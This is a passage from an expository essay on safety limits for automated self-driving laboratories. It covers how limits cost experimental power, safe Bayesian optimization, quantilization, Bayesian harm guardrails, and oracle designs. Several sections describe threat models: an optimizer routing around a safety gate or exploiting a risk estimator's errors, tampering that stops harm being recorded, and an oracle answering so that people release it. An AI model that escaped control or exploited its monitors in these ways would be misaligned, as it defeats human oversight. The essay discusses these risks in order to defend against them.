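Approvals should also lapse when a campaign ends, because people rarely remove old permissions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the system trusts. Claude Code now suspends the broadest rules when a user switches to automatic review and restores them if the user switches back.

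Standing approvals that expire very quickly would bring back the fatigue they were meant to reduce. An approval should instead lapse when something it relied on changes, as in the trapped-ion filter, which ties each permit to an exact call. Toronto's instrument can hold 20 waiting runs, so the software should also recheck each waiting run if the limits change.

Anyone in the laboratory should be able to stop a campaign immediately. They should usually be able to tighten a limit too, but tightening a limit on a material that makes an experiment safer can create a hazard. In Toronto, people used sodium thiosulfate to stop the reactions. If a robot did this step and somebody cut the permitted amount of thiosulfate halfway through an experiment, the robot might be unable to neutralize the oxidants already in the wells. The software should reserve whatever an experiment needs to finish safely,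 and apply the new limit only to experiments that haven't started.

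## Measuring how much experimental power the limits cost

Before approving a looser limit, a reviewer should find out how much experimental power the current one takes away. This was easy in Toronto, because the researcher wanted every well measured and 20 injections might not have been enough. Usually, though, nobody sees the results of the experiments a limit blocks, so the laboratory has to estimate what it is missing.

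Expected information gain (EIG), the score from the earlier bottle example, offers one way to do this. Write E for all the experiments under consideration and S for the permitted ones. The cost of the limits is then

cost(S) = max over e in E of EIG(e) − max over e in S of EIG(e)

This is the gain from the best experiment in E minus the gain from the best permitted experiment. It can't be negative, because every permitted experiment is also in E.

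Suppose the limits forbid boiling the contents of the unlabelled bottle, which leaves only the conductivity probe. If the probe never errs, one reading provides one bit of information, the same as boiling, so nothing is lost. If the probe is wrong one time in ten, one reading provides only 0.53 bits, a loss of 0.47 bits. The laboratory can make up for this by taking more readings. After three, the average remaining uncertainty is about 0.14 bits, and further readings reduce it towards zero, so the limit delays the answer but doesn't prevent it.

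But repeating the reading helps only if the errors are independent. If something in the water makes the probe misread that bottle every time, a second reading adds no information, and the 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain as long as boiling is banned.

In general, a set of experiments can't separate two hypotheses that predict the same results for every experiment in the set. To find the permanent cost, the designer puts such hypotheses into the same group g and calculates

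remaining uncertainty = Σ P(g) · H(T | g)

where P(g) is the probability that the truth lies in the group and H(T | g) is the entropy within it. If every group contains a single hypothesis, the limits can delay the answer but can't prevent it.

### Eight bottles, one with salt water

Suppose one of eight bottles holds salt water and the other seven hold plain water. Each bottle is equally likely to be the salty one, so the starting uncertainty is three bits. The probe never errs, and it can detect salt in a mixture of drops from several bottles.

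When the system can choose any test, it first mixes drops from four of the eight bottles. The result rules out half the bottles, which provides one bit of information. The system then tests two of the remaining four and one of the remaining two, so it always finishes in three tests.

Now suppose a rule forbids mixing liquids from different bottles, as a cautious chemist might insist if the contents were unknown. Each test now checks one bottle. The first has a one in eight chance of finding the salt, and its expected gain is

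(1/8) · log₂ 8 + (7/8) · log₂ (8/7) ≈ 0.54 bits

The system may find the salt on any test from the first to the seventh. If all seven are negative, the salt must be in the eighth bottle, which doesn't need testing. The average is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) / 8 = 4.375 tests, and the worst case is seven.

A different rule allows mixing but keeps bottles 7 and 8 sealed. If the salt is in one of those two, the other six will all test negative, so the system can work out that it is in 7 or 8 but not which, since only a forbidden test would separate them. This case has probability 2/8 and leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.25 bits, however long the campaign runs.

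| Rule | Gain from the first test | Average number of tests | Worst case | Uncertainty left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test | 1 bit | 3 | 3 | None |
| One bottle per test | 0.54 bits | 4.375 | 7 | None |
| Mixing allowed, two bottles sealed | 1 bit | 2.75 | 3 | 0.25 bits on average |

The formula for lost experimental power gives a misleading comparison here. For the first test, it puts the loss from the ban on mixing at 0.46 bits and the loss from the seals at zero. But the ban only slows the campaign down, while the seals can leave the question unanswered. The formula covers only the next experiment, so it shows a loss from the seals only when bottles 7 and 8 are the last two left. A designer should therefore also calculate the uncertainty remaining at the end of the campaign.

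Delays can also become serious as the number of hypotheses grows. With 1,024 bottles, free choice takes ten tests, while testing one bottle at a time takes about 512 on average. At 15 minutes per test, the search takes two and a half hours with free choice and an average of more than five days without mixing. With a limit of 100 tests, an experimenter who can't mix bottles will fail to find the salt about 90% of the time.

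A permanent loss of information may not matter. If the laboratory only wants fresh water, it can throw away both sealed bottles and use the other six. Losing that quarter of a bit would matter much more if the two bottles needed different treatment.

### What refused proposals reveal

The formula requires the best experiment in E, but nobody can list every possible experiment. A laboratory can start with its log of refused proposals and compare each one's predicted gain with that of the experiment it ran instead. If the gate refused a proposal with a predicted gain of 0.9 bits and the laboratory ran one with 0.6, the refusal reduced the predicted gain by about 0.3 bits.

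This estimate can be too high or too low. The proposal with the highest predicted gain often ranks first partly because its gain was overestimated. But if the selector can choose only from the permitted menu, it never proposes anything else, and its log will show no loss of experimental power. The laboratory can address this second problem by occasionally having the selector rank a wider menu with execution switched off. If permitted experiments still rank near the top, the limits probably took away little experimental power in that campaign.

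### How a known-safe region grows

The permitted sets discussed so far are fixed, but some systems start with a small set and enlarge it as they learn. They usually rely on Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose the next setting.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed a version called SafeOpt that should never try a setting whose result falls below a safety threshold. People first supply a starting set of settings that they know to be safe. The designer also supplies a number L, the most that the result can change per unit of distance between settings. SafeOpt accepts a new setting x′ if some setting x that it has already accepted satisfies

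lower bound at x − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ threshold

The lower bound is the lowest plausible value at x under the model. SafeOpt accepts x′ only if x′ would be safe even if the value fell from that bound as fast as it possibly could between x and x′.

Suppose the leaf-dye laboratory wants to find the temperature that releases the most dye, but the leaves foam and the foam must stay below the rim of the vessel. The original SafeOpt uses one quantity as both the objective and the safety measure. Later versions separate them, so the laboratory can use the amount of dye as the objective and the gap between foam and rim as the safety measure. At 40 °C the gap is 10 mm, and the designer knows that it never changes by more than 1 mm per degree, so SafeOpt can allow temperatures up to 50 °C. At 50 °C it measures a gap of 6 mm, which extends the limit to 56 °C. The gap there is 3 mm, which extends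 it to 59 °C. The allowed range keeps growing in smaller and smaller steps toward 60 °C, where the gap closes.

From the accepted settings that might be the best and those that might allow the accepted region to grow, SafeOpt measures the one with the most uncertain result. Sui and colleagues tested a simpler method that always picks the accepted setting with the highest plausible result. It sometimes got stuck because it skipped poor settings at the edge of the region, where measurements would have let the region grow to include better ones.

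### An optimum beyond an unsafe gap

Now suppose the vessel would overflow anywhere between 60 and 70 °C, but the foam collapses above 70 °C and the leaves release the most dye at 75 °C. SafeOpt will never try 75 °C, because it would first have to accept a setting close enough to show that 75 °C is safe, and the settings between 60 and 70 °C are all unsafe. It will report the best temperature below 60 °C, and its results will not indicate that a better one exists.

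A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help without more information. Sui and colleagues define the reachable set as everything that repeated steps of this kind could establish as safe, given how accurately the algorithm can learn the function. They show that no algorithm with the same accuracy and assumptions could establish anything outside this set as safe. They therefore guarantee only that their algorithm will, with high probability, find a setting within a chosen error of the best reachable one. Newer methods have the same limitation. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) guarantees convergence only to the best point within a reachable set.

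Caution can shrink the reachable set further. If readings may be off by 1 mm, the software has to keep an extra millimetre of margin, so the region stops growing at about 59 °C. The value of L also matters, especially if the equipment offers only certain settings. Suppose readings are exact but the heater can be set only in steps of 5 °C. With L at 1 mm per degree, SafeOpt reaches 55 °C. If a more cautious designer doubles L, it stops at 45 °C, where the gap is 8 mm and the rule allows only 4 more degrees, less than one step.

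*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, also warns that a search with a poor starting set and cautious settings may never leave the region where it began. This is partly because designers often use one smoothness bound for the whole range. According to *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), functions are likely to be least smooth in the unsafe areas, so a bound that covers those areas is stricter than the safe areas need. The paper proposes separate bounds for small blocks of the range, which let the search move faster where the function is smooth. Separate bounds reduce excessive caution, but they don't let the search cross a gap that is actually unsafe.

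If a small trial shows that 75 °C is safe, people can cross the gap by adding that temperature to the starting set, and SafeOpt will explore from there as well. They can also let SafeOpt change another variable, such as the amount of leaves. Half the leaves might produce little foam at any temperature, so the system could raise the temperature first and then increase the amount.

But SafeOpt treats each setting as a separate choice, and a real vessel has to warm up through 65 °C to reach 75 °C. Heating a full load of leaves to 75 °C is unsafe even if 75 °C itself is safe. The laboratory would have to heat the water first and then add the leaves, which it can do only if its vocabulary allows that order.

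Sui and colleagues measured some of these effects on 100 artificial functions, starting from 100 different safe points in each. After 100 trials, an optimizer with no safety rule had, on average, found better values than the best one that could be reached safely. The difference directly measures how much worse the results are on those functions when the search must stay safe. The unrestricted optimizer had also sampled unsafe points, which SafeOpt was very unlikely to do.

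In another test, the algorithms recommended films from a set of 1,682 and had to avoid any that the user would rate below average. All of them found a top-rated film quickly, so the safety rule reduced performance by almost nothing. The safe methods also had higher average ratings because they recommended fewer bad films. A third test used data on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured rats, where some settings are painful. The safe methods explored a large part of the reachable set, while the unrestricted method soon violated the limit. How much a safety rule reduces performance therefore depends heavily on whether there are good settings near the starting point.

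### What a known limit would have cost in Toronto

If chemists can write the limits down beforehand, an optimizer doesn't need to use experiments to find them. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues, 2022) addresses this case. Even an efficient optimizer can't find a result that the limits exclude, so the loss of experimental power depends on what lies outside them.

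Such losses can be calculated for the Toronto dye study because the laboratory measured the whole plate. The 24 reactions used from 0.5 to 4 equivalents of oxidant (its amount relative to the starting material). Potassium permanganate at 4 equivalents gave the most dye. The table shows what would have remained under four hypothetical limits, based on the dye amounts reported by Liu and colleagues.

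| Hypothetical limit | Reactions excluded | Best remaining result, as a share of the overall best |
|---|---|---|
| No permanganate | 4 of 24 | 8% |
| At most 2 equivalents of oxidant | 6 of 24 | 78% |
| At most 0.5 equivalents of oxidant | 18 of 24 | 30% |
| Permanganate only | 20 of 24 | 100% |

The number of excluded experiments is a poor measure of how much experimental power a limit removes. A limit that excluded 20 of the 24 reactions would have lost nothing, while one that excluded only four would have lost 92% of the dye. A cautious reviewer might well exclude permanganate because it is a strong oxidant, and the remaining results would not have shown how much better it was.

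These figures are rough. Liu and colleagues ran each condition in only one well and estimate the uncertainty of each measurement at about 13%. A separate analysis with the instrument maker's software put the second figure at 85% instead of 78%. The permanganate results also rise and fall strangely as the loading increases, from 30% to 78%, then 27%, then 100%. The dip at 2 equivalents could be a real effect or a fault in one well. Either way, a search that raised the loading step by step until the result got worse would have settled on 1 equivalent and lost about a fifth of the dye.

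The loss also depends on the objective. Excluding permanganate would have caused no loss if the aim had been to compare the five other oxidant systems.

### Replaying the Toronto campaign with smaller budgets

A budget is also a limit, but a campaign that measured every well doesn't show how good the agent's choices are when it has to leave some out. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns with the archived data. The agent, which used the language model Claude Opus 5, had the same tools and checks as before. When it chose a well, a simulated instrument returned the measurement that the real instrument had made earlier. A campaign succeeded if the agent identified the best of the 28 wells.

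| Injections allowed | Campaigns | Successes | Chance that random choice includes the best well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 4% |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 7% |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 43% |
| 16 | 3 | 3 | 57% |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 71% |
| 24 | 3 | 3 | 86% |
| 28 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

On this plate, reducing the budget from 28 injections to eight seems to have had no downside if the only aim was to find the best condition. The agent typically measured the well with that condition at about its seventh injection, while a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. At 15 minutes per injection, the agent's order saves nearly two hours, minus the time it spent reasoning, which was 10 to 24 minutes per campaign for budgets of 8 to 24 injections.

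The samples are very small, though. Two successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 99%. Even three out of three, the result with eight injections, is compatible with a rate as low as 37%. All the campaigns used the same plate, so they can't show whether eight injections would be enough for a different reaction.

Random choice is also a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't compare the agent with a fixed schedule or an ordinary optimizer. A simple schedule that tested each oxidant system at its highest loading, in plate order, would have measured the best well at its fifth injection. This schedule was devised in hindsight, but a chemist could easily have thought of it beforehand.

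A larger budget did help in ranking the six oxidant systems. Every campaign with 12 or more injections ranked them all correctly, so a laboratory that wanted the ranking would have had reason to go beyond eight. The agent was instructed to find this ranking and the best loading of each system, and to minimize injections.

The campaign with 28 injections had enough for the whole plate. The agent worked through the wells in sequence and didn't measure the best one until its 21st injection. Liu and colleagues suggest that a generous budget encourages broad coverage, and recommend that a person choose the budget deliberately and state whether speed or coverage matters more. The advice is sensible, but it is based on a single run. The plate's layout may also explain much of the delay. Permanganate was in the fifth of seven rows, so an agent going row by row would reach the best well 20th, even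 without repeating any measurements. If permanganate had been in the first row, the same agent would have reached that well fourth.

### Can a few operations make almost any molecule?

Perhaps limits usually remove little experimental power because chemistry needs so few basic operations. Leroy Cronin, whose group developed the XDL language, has made the strongest claim of this kind. In *Chemputer and chemputation*, Cronin, Pagel and Sharma (2026) argue that one reconfigurable machine can in principle make any stable molecule that chemists can isolate, with every operation built from four primitives: add matter, subtract matter, add energy and subtract energy. Drying, for example, means adding energy and then subtracting the water. Distillation means heating the liquid, removing the vapour, cooling it and collecting it.

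Even if four operations are enough for all of chemistry, a short list of instructions can still limit which experiments are possible. The four operations have no bounds, so they permit far more than 20 bounded ones. "Add energy", for example, covers any temperature, while the leaf-dye laboratory's "heat" stops at 80 °C.

The reagents are also less restricted than they first appear. The paper's preprint, *Chemputer and Chemputation* (Cronin, Pagel and Sharma, 2024), describes the set of reagents as "finite, but extensible". An allowlist is finite, but the system can't extend it, and this can rule out whole classes of molecules. Chemical reactions don't turn one element into another, so a shelf without nitrogen can't produce a molecule that contains it. The leaf-dye laboratory could never make the Toronto dye from its water, salt, vinegar and baking soda.

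The universality argument also depends heavily on its definitions. Cronin and colleagues count a molecule as a target only if it is "accessible by chemputation" in a detectable amount. Their claim that a finite sequence of steps leads to every target rests on this definition and on the axiom that reactions take finite time. They also assume that a route to each target can be constructed. The argument therefore supports a narrower but still useful conclusion, that a single programmable machine can carry out any route that exists if it has the necessary reagents, hardware and accuracy. It doesn't show that a route exists for every molecule a chemist might draw.

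If each step goes wrong with probability ε and the molecule needs at least a steps, only a fraction (1 − ε)ᵃ of the copies will be perfect. For 50 steps, this is about 61% with a 1% error rate and about 0.5% with a 10% error rate. At the higher rate, the machine would have to start nearly 200 copies for each perfect one. Cronin and colleagues therefore require the machine to check its results as it goes and correct any errors.

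Gahler, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, added steps to XDL that run only if a measurement meets some condition, such as a mixture turning red. They argue that this makes XDL Turing complete, meaning it can express any procedure a computer can, given unlimited time and memory. To demonstrate this, they used coloured liquids in vials as the memory of a simple computer, which correctly added 5 and 3.

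Adding numbers with coloured water shows that the machine can follow complicated logic, but doesn't test whether it can make difficult molecules. Gahler and colleagues limit their chemical claim to substances with a known route. Their demonstration also needs steps that depend on measurements, and the trapped-ion filter won't approve such steps automatically. A laboratory with the same rule would lose both the general logic and the error correction within a single program.

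Experience supports a weaker version of the claim. The preprint reports more than 100 XDL programs run on modular machines, ranging from single steps to longer routes. Foresight Institute's *The First Programmable Turing Complete Chemical Computer*, a summary of a talk by Cronin, gives his estimate that the machine could perform 95% of organic synthesis with the right components. However, Cronin invented the machine, and "the right components" could include a lot of extra hardware.

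A laboratory can estimate how much a proposed vocabulary would restrict its work by counting how many of its last 200 protocols the vocabulary could express. If 190 fit, the limits probably won't get in the way of routine experiments. The laboratory should still review the other ten, because they may include the experiments it learned the most from. The count also leaves out any kind of experiment the laboratory has never tried.

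### Select agents and safer surrogates

US rules on dangerous microbes offer a rare chance to study how much limits hinder research across a whole field. Select agents are microbes and toxins that the government considers a severe potential threat to health or agriculture. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 tightened the rules on who may work with them and how laboratories must secure them. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, examined publications on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus before and after these laws. They compared them with publications on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the rules don't cover.

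The number of papers per year rose, new authors joined the field, and more organizations worked together, but each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding as before. Turnover among authors also increased, a change that didn't appear in the research on *Klebsiella*.

The rules shouldn't be blamed for the whole increase in cost per paper. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the government spent far more on biodefence. If a field's funding rises tenfold and its output triples, each paper costs more than three times as much even if the rules have no effect. Some of the money paid for buildings and vaccine development, which produce few papers. The comparison with *Klebsiella* can't separate these effects, because *Klebsiella* research didn't get the same surge of money. The surge may also have hidden some of the damage from the rules, since output could have risen more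 under looser ones. Publication counts also leave out experiments that researchers never attempted because of the paperwork.

Researchers can recover some of the experimental power lost to the limits by using a surrogate, a safer organism that resembles the dangerous one in the property they want to study. Almond processors, for example, have to show that their heat treatment kills *Salmonella*, but nobody wants to bring *Salmonella* into a food factory. They instead use a harmless strain of another bacterium, *Enterococcus faecium*, that survives heat on almonds at least as well. If the treatment kills the surrogate, it should also kill *Salmonella*. However, the surrogate would be useless for studying how *Salmonella* makes people ill.

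A surrogate that gives the same result as the real organism nine times out of ten is like the unreliable conductivity probe, except that repeating the test adds little, because if the two organisms differ, the surrogate will give the same wrong result every time. Testing a second, different surrogate would be more informative than repeating the test with the first.

Self-driving laboratories could use surrogates for most of a search and the real material only at the end. For example, a campaign might run 200 experiments with a harmless surrogate in tier 1, then five with the real organism in tier 3, under stricter approvals. Those five should include some runners-up, because the surrogate may have ranked the best candidates in the wrong order.

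## Whether an optimizer finds its way around the limits

A campaign that tests 200 candidates on a surrogate and keeps the best five selects for anything that raises a score, including errors in the surrogate. The same effect can undermine limits. If bad experiments get past a gate and score highly, the campaign will favour them, even if it has no goal of defeating the gate.

In the leaf-dye laboratory, this could happen in several ways:

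- *Permitted steps add up to a forbidden one.* The reagent list includes a weak salt solution but not a strong one. Suppose strong salt draws out more dye. The search may settle on two hours at 80 °C in an open vessel, which evaporates some of the water and leaves a stronger solution.
- *The experiment depends on an error in the gate.* The simulator leaves out foam, so protocols that foam can pass. If foaming leaves also release more dye, these protocols rise to the top of the ranking.
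- *Effects build up across runs.* Each run may splash 0.1 mL onto the tray. A selector that maximizes results per day favours short runs, and 400 short runs leave 40 mL on the tray, although each one stays within its limits.
- *People widen the limit.* The selector ranks 85 °C first every morning and the gate refuses it every morning. After two weeks, somebody raises the cap to 90 °C.

### Ten bad experiments in a million

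Suppose a selector considers a million candidate experiments, of which 10,000 (1%) are hazardous. The gate misses one in every 1,000 hazardous experiments, so ten get through. Assume for simplicity that it never rejects an acceptable experiment, so 990,010 experiments may run.

Suppose a gate approves about a million experiments, ten of which are hazardous. A laboratory that picked approved experiments at random would run a hazardous one about once in 100,000 picks. A maximizer always runs the approved experiment with the highest score. If hazard is unrelated to score, that experiment is no more likely to be hazardous than a random pick. If hazardous experiments score far above the rest, the maximizer will almost surely pick one, even though the gate's error rate is the same in both cases.

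This happens only if hazard and score are fairly strongly linked. Suppose the scores of acceptable experiments follow a bell curve, and the scores of the ten hazardous ones follow the same curve shifted upward.

| Average advantage of the hazardous experiments, in standard deviations | Chance that the top scorer is hazardous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.08% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 4 | 87% |
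| 5 | More than 99% |

A small scoring advantage isn't enough to make a hazardous experiment the likely choice, because the best of the 990,000 acceptable experiments already scores nearly five standard deviations above average. But an advantage of one standard deviation makes the maximizer about 80 times as likely as random selection to choose a hazardous experiment. If hazardous experiments score worse than average, the maximizer is less likely than random selection to choose one.

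The risk also depends on how many candidates the selector considers. A list of 1,000 candidates contains about ten hazardous ones, and the gate has a 1% chance of missing at least one of them. The maximizer can choose only from its list, so its risk is at most 1% per choice, however strong the link. But if each round uses a new list, the cumulative risk could reach 63% after 100 rounds.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Suppose a selector changes a hazardous experiment after each refusal, and the gate has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of missing each version. The chance that at least one version gets through is about 1% after ten versions and about 50% after 700.

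### When a hazardous experiment is also an informative one

When the score is a yield or a speed, hazard often rises with it, because hotter, stronger and larger experiments tend to be more hazardous and to score higher. In Toronto, the highest loading of a strong oxidant gave the most dye.

The link with information gain is less direct. Informativeness can correlate with the gate's errors even if it doesn't correlate with hazard. An experiment whose outcome everyone can predict provides no information, so a selector that maximizes information gain favours unfamiliar experiments, and these tend to be where incompatibility tables and simulators are least reliable. Suppose that the ten hazardous experiments the gate missed are all among the 10,000 least familiar candidates. A selector that picked at random from the permitted part of this group would hit one about once in 1,000 draws, 100 times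 as often as before.

Some questions are about the hazard itself. If the laboratory wants to know the temperature at which the leaves foam over, the most informative measurements are close to that temperature.

Other features of information gain favour safe experiments. An experiment can't remove more uncertainty than there is, so the score has a ceiling, and a hazardous experiment can at most tie with a safe one that removes all the uncertainty. In the example of the unlabelled bottle, a rule that breaks ties in favour of smaller amounts and lower temperatures would choose a reliable probe over boiling. A yield usually has no such ceiling within the range the laboratory can reach. Accidents can also destroy information, since a vessel that overflows may leave nothing to measure.

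### Picking a good option instead of the best

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, a way to limit how much selection can increase harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each action in a set. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q.

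Picking only from the top fraction q raises the probability of the actions in it by a factor of 1/q, and reduces the probability of all others to zero. For any harm that can't be negative, it follows that

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution

With q = 1%, the expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of a random draw. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or how harm relates to the score. Taylor also showed that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of cap on harm.

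The next table applies this to the 990,010 permitted experiments. The scores are in standard deviations above the average. The risks are worst cases, in which all ten hazardous experiments are in the fraction the selector picks from.

| Rule | Average score | Risk per draw | Risk over 1,000 independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 0 | 1 in 99,000 | 1% |
| Random pick from the top 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 9,900 | 10% |
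| Random pick from the top 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 990 | 64% |
| Random pick from the top 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 99 | Nearly 100% |
| Top scorer | 4.9 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

For a single choice, picking from the top 1% gives more than half the maximizer's score at about a thousandth of its worst-case risk. But over 1,000 draws, this risk bound allows about one hazardous experiment on average, so it no longer rules anything out. Self-driving laboratories can easily run that many experiments.

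Quantilizing each step separately gives a weaker limit on harm that requires several steps. Suppose an accident needs three particular steps in a row, and a random choice has a 1 in 100 chance of producing each one, so the whole sequence has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the system quantilizes each step with q = 10%, the probability of each step can rise tenfold, and that of the sequence can rise to 1 in 1,000. If it ranks complete protocols and quantilizes once, the limit is 1 in 100,000. A laboratory should therefore apply the rule to whole protocols, or ideally to whole campaigns.

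MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games, where each choice affects later ones. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to such sequences of choices and gives an efficient way to calculate what to do, but it assumes that the costs are independent in a certain sense. A laboratory whose residues accumulate in one waste bottle may not satisfy such an assumption.

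The protection also depends heavily on the base distribution. Random sequences of permitted instructions would mostly be useless as experiments. Protocols written by chemists would be more useful, but the quantilizer then starts from the chemists' accident rate. If one in 10,000 of their protocols causes an accident, q = 1% guarantees only a rate of at most one in 100. *When to use quantilization* explains why people's past behaviour is still a reasonable starting point. Designers may forget to penalize some failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves.

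A laboratory can get nearly the same protection without ranking every permitted experiment. It can draw 100 of them at random and run the one with the highest score. No experiment becomes more than 100 times as likely to be run than under a single random draw, and the average score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.7 for the top 1%.

Another variation, discussed by commenters in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, is to discard the very highest scorers. This helps with a single choice if the disasters are concentrated at the extreme top. For example, the laboratory could skip the top 0.1% and pick from the rest of the top 1%. If all ten hazardous experiments are in the top 0.1%, the risk falls to zero. If none of them are, the risk rises slightly, from 1 in 990 to 1 in 891, because the same ten are now in a smaller pool.

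### Sampling and harm estimates in Scientist AI

Scientist AI's sampling also limits how much selection can raise the risk. If each experiment's chance of being selected is proportional to its information gain, selection can raise the risk over a random draw by a factor of at most the highest gain divided by the average gain. If one bit remains to be learned and the average permitted experiment provides 0.05 bits, no experiment can become more than 20 times as likely to be selected, so the risk in the earlier example is at most about 1 in 5,000 per draw. The limit is looser if the system favors high-gain experiments more strongly. If it squared the gains before sampling, for example, the factor could be as high as 400.

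The proposal's other protection is a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how such a guardrail could be reliable when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' predictions fails if the correct member is in a small minority. Following the most pessimistic member is safe, but one member with an absurd theory could then block everything.

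Their solution is to consult only theories that remain plausible given the data, and use the highest harm estimate among them. Suppose there are three theories about a new mixture:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| The ingredients don't react | 90% | 0.1% |
| They react slowly | 9% | 1% |
| They react violently | 1% | 50% |

The average prediction is about 0.7%, so a guardrail that rejected mixtures with an average above 2% would approve this one. The cautious guardrail keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. With α = 0.05, it keeps the first two theories, uses the higher of their estimates, 1%, and approves the mixture. With α = 0.01, it also keeps the theory that predicts a violent reaction, which raises its estimate to 50%, and it rejects the mixture.

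The designer chooses α using a theorem. If α is less than δ times the true theory's probability before any data came in, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the true chance of harm. If the theory predicting the violent reaction is true and started at 5%, an α below 0.0025 gives 95% confidence.

This guarantee covers every possible proposal in every round and doesn't require the data to be a random sample, so in theory an optimizer can't get around the guardrail by searching for its worst misjudgments. But the theorem assumes that the true theory is among those considered and that the system calculates the probabilities exactly. A practical system would have to estimate them with a neural network, and an optimizer could exploit the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned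 to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

They also tested guardrails in a simple game designed so that high rewards are dangerous. On each of up to 25 turns, an agent chooses among ten actions with unknown rewards, and the game ends in an explosion if the reward exceeds a threshold. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true harm probability of 50%. Values in between did about as well as simply averaging the theories' predictions.

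Even a guardrail given the true probabilities often failed when it allowed a 10% risk per action. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be about 93%. Keeping the total risk of a 36,000-reaction campaign below 5% would require a limit of about 1 in 700,000 per reaction. Few laboratories could estimate a probability that small, so most would need physical protections that reduce the harm when an estimate is wrong.

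A guardrail learns from records of harm, and those records can be wrong. The theories "an overflow occurred" and "the sensor recorded an overflow" make identical predictions as long as the sensor works. If an experiment coats the sensor with foam, the data will favour the second theory, and later overflows may appear harmless. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting interference with the recording process as a harm in itself. With a small enough α, the guardrail would probably still take both theories into account before the sensor first failed, so it could reject an experiment that was likely to cause that failure.

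### Choosing from a short list

Designers can also restrict the choices so much that how the system chooses hardly matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, study this for an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, escaping gives it the highest possible reward, and at least one answer would lead people to release it. Such an oracle will give that answer if it can, so they limit it to a list of answers that people know or strongly believe to be safe.

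In a laboratory, the selector could output a number from 1 to 32, each standing for an experiment that people had reviewed. Even a maximizer with a badly flawed score could then choose only from those 32. The protection comes entirely from the review, whereas a quantilizer can reduce the risk from experiments nobody has examined.

Combinations again cause the difficulty. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that two answers can each be safe alone but dangerous together. Even if every five-bit message is safe, a pair of them may not be, because two messages together can express 1,024 answers instead of 32.

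One proposed remedy is to reward an oracle only for its next answer and to settle that reward before asking anything else. The oracle then gains nothing from an answer that is useful only as preparation for a later one. Applied to a selector, this remedy would also rule out worthwhile plans, such as using one round to make an ingredient for the next. It wouldn't stop leftover liquid from one experiment from mixing with the next, so the laboratory would still have to clean the vessel or check the sequence of experiments.

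Limiting a system's answers doesn't stop them from influencing people. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites an argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an oracle offers little guarantee if the oracle's aims conflict with those of its users. The paper adds that advice about an outcome can change that outcome. For example, if a selector predicts that one line of research will succeed, the laboratory may give that line more equipment time, which makes success more likely.

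Bengio and colleagues suggest having their Scientist AI predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an oracle that earns rewards only on rare occasions when an automatic system scores the answer and no person sees it. They tested this with predictions of company profits, where people's reactions to a published prediction changed the result. The oracle learned to predict almost perfectly what profits would be if nobody saw its answer, but its published predictions remained inaccurate.

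Armstrong and O'Rourke propose funding both the research project an oracle chooses and a random one, and rewarding the oracle for the difference in results. A self-driving laboratory could similarly include some randomly chosen permitted experiments in each campaign. These would show whether the selector was any better than chance. They would also help detect routing around the limits, because the laboratory could compare how often alarms and near misses occurred in the selected and random experiments. A much higher rate among the selected ones would be a warning, although it could also mean that the best experiments are riskier.

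Random samples can also help reviewers resist pressure to widen a limit. People usually notice the refused proposals with the highest predicted benefit, and the prediction may leave out the side effects that the limit is meant to prevent. A reviewer who also sees ten randomly chosen proposals that the wider limit would allow can judge the change more fairly.

### Exploits found by digital evolution

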